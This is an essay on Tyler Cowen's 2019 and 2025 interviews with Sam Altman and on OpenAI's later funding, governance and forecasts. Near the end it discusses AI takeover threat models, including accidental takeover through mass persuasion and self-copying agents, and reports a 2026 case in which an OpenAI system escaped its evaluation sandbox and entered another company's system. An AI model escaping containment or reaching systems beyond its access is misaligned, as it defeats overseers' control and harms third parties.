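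That reply deals with only part of the problem, because Cowen had asked about humanity and Altman answered mostly about talented people moving to America. Poor migrants without special skills may gain the most from moving, and they would be the first to lose if the border closed. Altman didn't say how large the payment would be or who would fund it. When someone in the audience asked about Finland's trial of basic income, Altman said he thought the Finns had stopped it and that he would have loved to have results to discuss.

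He returned to job losses in an answer about schools. If AI "really does disemploy 80 percent of the world", he said, perhaps every child could have a great teacher, someone to care about and love them. In this hypothetical, the tutors would be people whom AI had put out of work. The idea fits his view that the main problem in education is human rather than technical. But parents without jobs couldn't pay the tutors, so it would need something like a basic income.

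When Cowen asked for the best case for cryptocurrency, Altman said he didn't expect countries to introduce a basic income soon. He imagined instead giving every person on Earth a coin and building a network so large that it could redistribute wealth "outside the control of any government". He thought this would be the most powerful economic network effect the world had seen.

A worldwide coin would avoid Cowen's immigration problem, since people would get it wherever they lived, but making it worth something is harder. A network effect can explain why people accept a coin that others accept, but somebody still has to provide the food and housing it buys. Giving the 2019 world population of about 7.7 billion the equivalent of $100 a month would have taken about $9 trillion a year, or around a tenth of world output. A government can tax people who would rather not pay, whereas a coin depends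 on rich people choosing to accept it. The scheme would also need a way to stop people from claiming twice. And if no government controlled it, voters could not change its rules, which fits poorly with Altman's wish for a system of governance that people like.

### Strategy and OpenAI's own documents

Altman said little about how OpenAI would reach its goal. He told a physics student from Berkeley that too many physicists were pursuing a grand unified theory, and that more of them should work on plasma models for fusion or come to OpenAI, because "physicists are usually the smartest people". He had played down raw intelligence in founders, but he evidently valued it more in researchers.

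He also said that much of what he hoped OpenAI would do in the next couple of years was work out how to tell "the positive AI story". He thought Silicon Valley had failed to offer a future in which everyone wins, and that it might need Hollywood's help.

Altman described no method for making AI safe. He expected fusion to produce more energy than it consumed within ten years, but he gave no date for AGI. His earlier predictions about AGI had been vague. In 2015 he thought superhuman AI was probably decades away, and in 2017 he expected the merge of humans and machines sooner than most people did. He also didn't explain how OpenAI would pay for its work. Cowen didn't ask him about any of these topics, but OpenAI's publications from the time cover some of them.

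The oldest of them is the 2018 Charter, in which OpenAI set out its principles. OpenAI called the timeline to AGI uncertain and promised to use any influence over the technology for everyone's benefit and to avoid concentrating power unduly. This is close to what Altman told Cowen about distribution, but the Charter also has a commitment that he didn't mention. If another careful project with similar values came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing and help it. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI worried that a race would leave no time for safety. It promised research on how to make AGI safe, but had no finished method.

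Seventeen days after the interview, OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) introduced GPT-2, a program trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word, which could write convincing paragraphs. OpenAI feared that people would use it to produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it released only a much smaller version. It called this an experiment and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. In May it released a larger version and shared the biggest ones with selected partners, to give people time to adapt between releases. It later released the full model too (OpenAI, *GPT-2 1.5B release*).

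OpenAI worried that people would misuse GPT-2, not that the model had aims of its own. But the staged release partly addresses the problem of irreversible decisions. OpenAI could not recall a published model, but it could release a weaker one first and watch what happened. This works only if the stronger model's problems show up in the weaker one, and if other laboratories don't publish something similar first. OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could already reproduce its results.

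OpenAI answered the funding question six weeks after the interview, with its new for-profit company. It said it would need to invest billions of dollars in the coming years, mostly in computing and staff. It called the company "capped-profit". The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, so a $10 million investment could return up to $1 billion. Anything above the cap would go to the non-profit, which also controlled the company. Only a minority of the non-profit's board could hold a financial stake, and those members could not vote on decisions where investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

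This was a large change. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter* quotes Altman saying in 2017 that OpenAI was a non-profit because it never wanted to make decisions to benefit shareholders. His silence about funding in January doesn't show that he was hiding anything, because he had already discussed it on Y Combinator's November 2018 podcast. He said there that working out how to fund such work was one of his big projects that year, that he thought he was close to an answer, and that he hoped to share more in the first quarter of 2019. He also told Cowen that the most important invention of the Industrial Revolution was the joint-stock corporation, because it aligned the interests of investors, workers and risk takers. He was answering a question about the origins of venture capital, so the remark isn't strong evidence that he had the new company in mind.

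The new structure quickly brought in money. Fortune reported in July that Microsoft had invested $1 billion. The cap did less to settle who would share the gains, because it would make no difference unless the first investors' money grew more than a hundredfold, and OpenAI didn't explain how the non-profit would pass the surplus on to the public. OpenAI did warn in the same announcement that AGI could produce an economy that grew out of control without improving people's lives, a danger Altman had left out of his case for growth.

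## How the interview has been read since OpenAI's rise

Few people have published anything about the 2019 interview since ChatGPT made Altman famous. A 2025 book by the journalist Karen Hao comes closest to a critical reading, and it uses the story about Napoleon that Altman told Cowen. Cowen also returned to one of his questions from 2019 when Altman came back on the podcast in 2025. Other links between the 2019 answers and later events come from comparing the records of each, and critics have said little about them.

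### Napoleon and the French motto

Cowen asked what Altman would think if Napoleon turned up at Y Combinator at 21, before he was famous. Altman said he would definitely fund him, and called him a deeply flawed human, "but man, impressive". Altman had read a book of Napoleon's sayings, and Napoleon's understanding of human psychology had stayed with him most. He saw the same trait in YC's best founders.

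Altman's example was a passage that he thought applied to the United States in 2019. Napoleon had considered the motto "liberty, equality, brotherhood" and decided that the French didn't care about liberty or brotherhood. They did care about equality, but they also wanted status. A ruler who knew this could build a system to control people who said one thing and felt another. Altman said he was glad that Napoleon did not run the United States, because Napoleon had understood something deep and used it for power.

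Cowen then asked what Altman had changed his mind about lately. Altman said that a cultural war on the right and an economic war on the left were now in conflict, and that things could get much worse in America, much faster than he had thought. He mentioned the years before the Second World War. Read alongside that answer, the Napoleon story sounds like a warning about politics as well as praise for a founder's skill.

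Karen Hao's *Empire of AI* (2025), a critical history of OpenAI, opens its chapter "A Formula for Empire" with the same anecdote and applies it to OpenAI. In her account, a grand mission first attracts talented people, then money and political support. It keeps working because it is vague enough for whoever is gathering the talent and capital to reinterpret it when circumstances change. She compares this to what Napoleon did with the motto.

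Her evidence is that OpenAI repeatedly changed its view of what its mission required. In 2015, it thought the mission required a non-profit that shared its research. It later decided that the mission allowed it to keep research secret, then to take investors' money, and then to sell access to models without publishing them. By 2024, it thought the mission meant giving as many people as possible cheap, powerful tools. OpenAI explained each change as loyalty to the original purpose.

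Altman says Napoleon worked out what people really want behind the words they repeat, while Hao says he changed what the words mean. Altman's account is closer to Hao's description of Altman himself as very good at sensing what people want to hear and saying it to them. If she is right, he was praising a talent of his own. But the interview is poor evidence that he has this talent, since people often admire skills they lack, and he did say that he wouldn't want Napoleon in charge.

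Hao's argument doesn't depend on the anecdote. In Tech Policy Press' *Decolonizing the Future*, she traced the idea of an AI empire to her own reporting for *MIT Technology Review* from 2019 on, when she kept finding companies with what she considered a colonial mindset.

Reviewers have been less convinced by the word "empire" than by Hao's reporting. PrometheusRoot's *Empire of AI*, an unsigned review, praises the portrait of Altman but objects that empires held territory with armies, collected taxes and made laws, whereas OpenAI has to obey American law and its customers can easily switch to a competitor. It also criticizes Hao for treating AGI as a story for raising money and for never showing how a pure non-profit could have kept up with richer laboratories. Tufte (2026), in *Empires of AI*, learned a lot from the book but had reservations about the metaphor.

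The complaint about money is the most serious objection to Hao's reading of the mission. OpenAI needed far more computing than donations could buy. Its leaders would have made many of the same changes whether they wanted power or only to pay for the research, so the changes can't show which motive they had.

Hao has a stronger case on vagueness. I'd Rather Be Writing's *Book review of 'Empire of AI'* found the competing interpretations of AGI to be the book's most interesting theme. In Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), Altman accepted the interviewer's working definition of AGI but added that people who get too hung up on the exact definition can miss the scale of what is happening. A loose definition makes it harder to hold OpenAI to its mission of making sure that AGI benefits everyone, though Altman's advice may be sensible for following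 the technology.

### Altman's return in 2025

Cowen interviewed Altman again on 17 October 2025 at a conference in Berkeley on technological progress. Conversations with Tyler (2025) released the recording on 5 November as episode 259. Cowen had asked two questions about AI in 2019, but nearly all of the new interview was about AI or OpenAI's business, including chips, advertising, hotel bookings and whether a language model could write a great poem.

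The clearest link to the first interview is a question about St. Louis. In the Conversations with Tyler transcript *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), Cowen reminds Altman of the question and raises the budget from $200 million to $1 billion. Altman says he would start something like Y Combinator in St. Louis and get a lot of founders who work on AI to move there. Cowen tells him he gave much the same answer last time. Altman, who had forgotten his earlier answer, takes the match as a good sign.

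In 2019 Altman would have hired good investors to run the fund, and he thought the plan might suit other Midwestern cities, but in 2025 he said it would work only because of what he personally could do. Cowen objected that AI companies cluster in the Bay Area, so moving them to St. Louis might work against the network effect Altman wanted to create. Altman still thought he could do it, but admitted this might be "hopelessly naive".

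He also returned to chess, which he had used earlier to show how soon machines outgrow their human partners. This time he pointed out that the best players don't mind that computers beat them, because they care about beating other people. He likewise thought an AI would eventually write a perfect poem and Cowen wouldn't care, because people value the human being behind a work. This is a fuller answer to the 2019 question about what work would remain for humans, although it applies better to poets and chess players than to accountants, since few customers care who prepared their tax return.

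Altman's ideas about sharing the gains had changed too. In 2019 he had talked about basic income and a coin for everyone on Earth. Now he said the most likely way for the world to get dramatically better was to put "a really great superintelligence in the hands of everybody" and let people work out what to do with it. Access to a tool is worth most to people with the time, health and money to use it, whereas cash also helps people who can't use it. He thought the social contract might have to change significantly, but said he didn't know how.

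### Accidental takeover and the last prompt

Altman said most people who think about AI safety worry either that bad people will use AI to do harm or that a misaligned AI will deliberately take over. He was more interested in the danger that AI models might take over the world by accident, which he thought got very little attention. If the whole world talks to one model, and the model keeps learning from those conversations, it could gradually convince people of something without anyone intending it.

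Cowen worried about this less than many of his friends in AI did. He said that, as a professor, he found people hard to persuade. Altman replied, "I hope you're right."

Cowen's experience is only partly relevant, because students hear one professor for a few months and also hear other professors who disagree with him. Altman said in the same interview that 10 per cent of the world, or about 800 million people, would use ChatGPT that week. If a model changed the minds of one in a hundred of those users on some question, eight million people would move in the same direction. A thousand human persuaders with different opinions would partly cancel each other out. The danger therefore depends less on how persuasive a model is than on how many people rely on the same one. Altman offered no evidence that such a shift had begun.

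Cowen's last question was which problem Altman would most like an expert to help him with. Altman asked him to imagine a finished superintelligence that has passed its safety tests, that people can still supervise, and that is about to improve itself and launch probes to the stars. Altman wanted to know what single prompt someone should type in before it starts. He had thought of the question when an acquaintance who was going to see the Dalai Lama offered to ask the Dalai Lama anything about AI for him. Altman had no answer himself.

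The probes also came up in 2019, when Altman said that people would get to decide only once how to build AI. The 2025 version is easier in one way, because it assumes that engineers have already made the machine safe. If people can still supervise it, they may also be able to correct a bad prompt. Altman was no closer to answering the remaining question of what people want. In 2019 he had suggested that humanity might decide as a whole, but the 2025 scene, which he meant "spiritually, not literally", has only one keyboard, and he didn't say who would use it.

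In *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman*, Cowen (2025) left both passages out of the excerpt on his blog, although they appear in the episode summary above it. He chose the exchange about GPT-6 and Altman's remark that it would be shameful if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complained that in Altman's second interview with Cowen, the two men seemed to have silently agreed not to mention existential risk (the risk that AI kills or permanently disempowers humanity) or the likelihood that AI would transform the world. This is fair for most of the conversation, in which Cowen asked about hotel commissions and the value of a college degree as if the economy would stay roughly as it was. It is less fair for the last few minutes, when Altman raised two kinds of AI takeover without prompting. But Cowen answered only the one about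 persuasion, and Altman did not estimate how likely either was.

Earlier in the interview, Cowen asked what anyone could do about an AI agent that nobody owns, running on computers in a hostile country. Altman said that an agent able to copy itself across the internet and empty bank accounts would need some oversight, but he didn't yet know the right response. In 2026, according to Fortune, an OpenAI system escaped its sandbox (a closed-off environment for testing programs) during an evaluation and got into another company's system. Altman called it OpenAI's biggest wake-up call. In 2015, he had wanted developers to do advanced work on computers with no network connection.

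### How the 2019 forecasts have turned out

Altman predicted the biggest technological wave yet but named neither a date nor a technology, so nobody could have proved him wrong. He was right, though, that the lull was temporary. ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and reached a tenth of the world's population within three years. By September 2026, Fortune reported, an unreleased OpenAI system had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize.

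He had also told Cowen that new companies would eventually beat the dominant companies of the day, as they had for centuries. OpenAI's rise fits that prediction, and in 2025 he conceded that it was now a big technology company. His claim that AI would produce more growth than all earlier technology combined is far more ambitious. Technology since the Industrial Revolution has raised average incomes more than tenfold, and AI has not yet had a comparable effect.

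The fusion forecast is more precise. Altman expected net gain within ten years, so by January 2029, and when Cowen asked how anyone would know, he said that "we'll just get out more electrons than we put in". This test is demanding because it counts all the electricity the machine uses. In December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got about 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light. This result, which many newspapers called net gain, did not meet Altman's test. The lasers had drawn roughly 300 megajoules from the grid, about a hundred times what the reaction released, and the laboratory generated no electricity from it.

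No fusion machine had passed Altman's test when he returned to the podcast. He was still very optimistic about fusion and expected fusion and solar power to dominate the energy supply in the long term. He said natural gas was the best short-term hope of easing the shortage of electricity for AI.

His forecast about cities has done worse, at least for AI. He expected the costs of the Bay Area to outweigh its network effects fairly soon, and about 30 smaller centres to grow up around the world. Instead, the most important wave of start-ups since 2019 gathered in the Bay Area. When Cowen asked in 2025 whether San Francisco would remain the centre of Western AI, Altman said that was the default, but added that he loved the city and was biased. His answer doesn't strictly contradict the forecast, since he never expected the new centres to become as dense as the Bay Area, and AI is only one industry.

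Altman did more to bring about his idea of a coin for everyone. He co-founded Worldcoin, which launched its currency in 2023 and later shortened its name to World. A device called the Orb photographs a person's irises and checks that they haven't signed up before. In many countries, new members then receive some of the currency. The iris check addresses one problem with the 2019 idea by making it hard to claim twice.

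World had verified only about 12 million people by the spring of 2025, or roughly one in 700 people worldwide. It also has not escaped "the control of any government", as Altman had imagined it would. Kenya suspended its operations in 2023, and Spain's data protection agency ordered it to stop collecting iris scans in 2024. A new currency can cross borders easily, but a company that scans eyes needs staff and equipment in each country, and local authorities can shut them down. World also gives out a token whose price fluctuates, rather than a regular income that people could live on.

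### "I should not get to make it by myself"

In 2019 Altman said he didn't know what deal humanity should make with AI, but knew he should not decide it alone. The closest thing to a check on him was the non-profit board that controlled OpenAI, which dismissed him on 17 November 2023. The board said only that he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

As *Empire of AI* describes it, the board couldn't enforce its decision to remove Altman. It gave the staff no further explanation. Greg Brockman resigned, Microsoft offered him and Altman jobs, and hundreds of employees threatened to leave. Because they now had somewhere else to work, the board risked being left with a company that had no staff. Even Ilya Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, said he regretted it. Altman returned within days, with a different board.

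The episode fits what Altman said in one respect, because he did not have the legal power to keep his job. But OpenAI's largest investor and its employees, many of whom owned a stake in the company, decided the outcome, rather than the "humans, as a whole" he had talked about in 2019. The directors were not elected either, and because they did not explain themselves, it is hard to judge whether they were protecting the public.

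In December 2024 OpenAI announced plans to restructure around a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company that must consider a public purpose as well as its shareholders. The non-profit would have kept shares but lost control. After months of criticism, OpenAI said in May 2025 that the non-profit would keep control. It completed the restructuring on 28 October, eleven days after Cowen's second interview with Altman, in which Cowen did not ask about it.

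The non-profit, now the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company and the right to appoint its directors. Microsoft received about 27 per cent. The plan removed the 2019 limit on investors' returns, so the public no longer has a claim on everything above a fixed multiple of their investment. The attorneys general of California and Delaware negotiated safety and governance conditions before letting the plan go ahead, which gave elected officials some say.

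Altman has since argued that this arrangement leaves OpenAI free to put safety first. Sataua (2026), in *Sam Altman learned at Y Combinator that powerful leaders can govern*, reported that Altman thought running YC had taught him the limits of authority. YC owned only a small share of each start-up, so he could persuade founders but not command them. "At best you can govern," he said. He told Fortune that OpenAI might have to slow down against its investors' interests, and that this would not be a hard decision.

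The comparison with YC works for OpenAI's dealings with governments and competitors, but less well inside OpenAI, where a chief executive can order a training run to stop. Altman called the decision easy partly because he thought OpenAI could slow down and still become "incredibly profitable". A harder test would be a delay that let a competitor take most of the market. He has already made some sacrifices. OpenAI has paused training runs to improve its safeguards, and he said safety concerns made this a bad time to sell shares to the public.

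In September 2026 Altman went further, after Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, called for the leading companies to slow down. Berkowitz (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*, reported Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. Altman wrote that he agreed with the call and that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks, according to Gupta (2026), in *Elon Musk, Sam Altman back Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's call to slow*. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026) reported that he accepted that slowing down would have drawbacks, but thought keeping the public's confidence in American AI companies justified them.

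Constantin (2026) reported in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, the people who test models for dangers. Carrying out an agreement is harder than announcing one, in part because American antitrust law can forbid competitors from agreeing to hold back a product, and Amodei also wanted an exemption from it. Altman told Fortune that he expected the companies to reach some agreement, and that governments would eventually have to coordinate too. Such an agreement would spread the decision beyond one person, but at first only to a handful of executives whose companies all gain from building AI.

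The following month Altman appeared on the podcast of John Collison, co-founder of the payments company Stripe. The episode's title gives Altman's position as "against a single superintelligence". That position is consistent with his hope in 2015 that many AIs would keep one another in check, and with his worry in 2025 about the whole world talking to one model.

Altman also returned, apparently unintentionally, to the "positive AI story" he had wanted OpenAI to tell in 2019. In an interview published as *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), he said one of his big disappointments was that his field had not explained well why AI's potential downsides were worth it. He said people heard that AI might cure cancer one day, and then pictured a future without a job or control over their lives.
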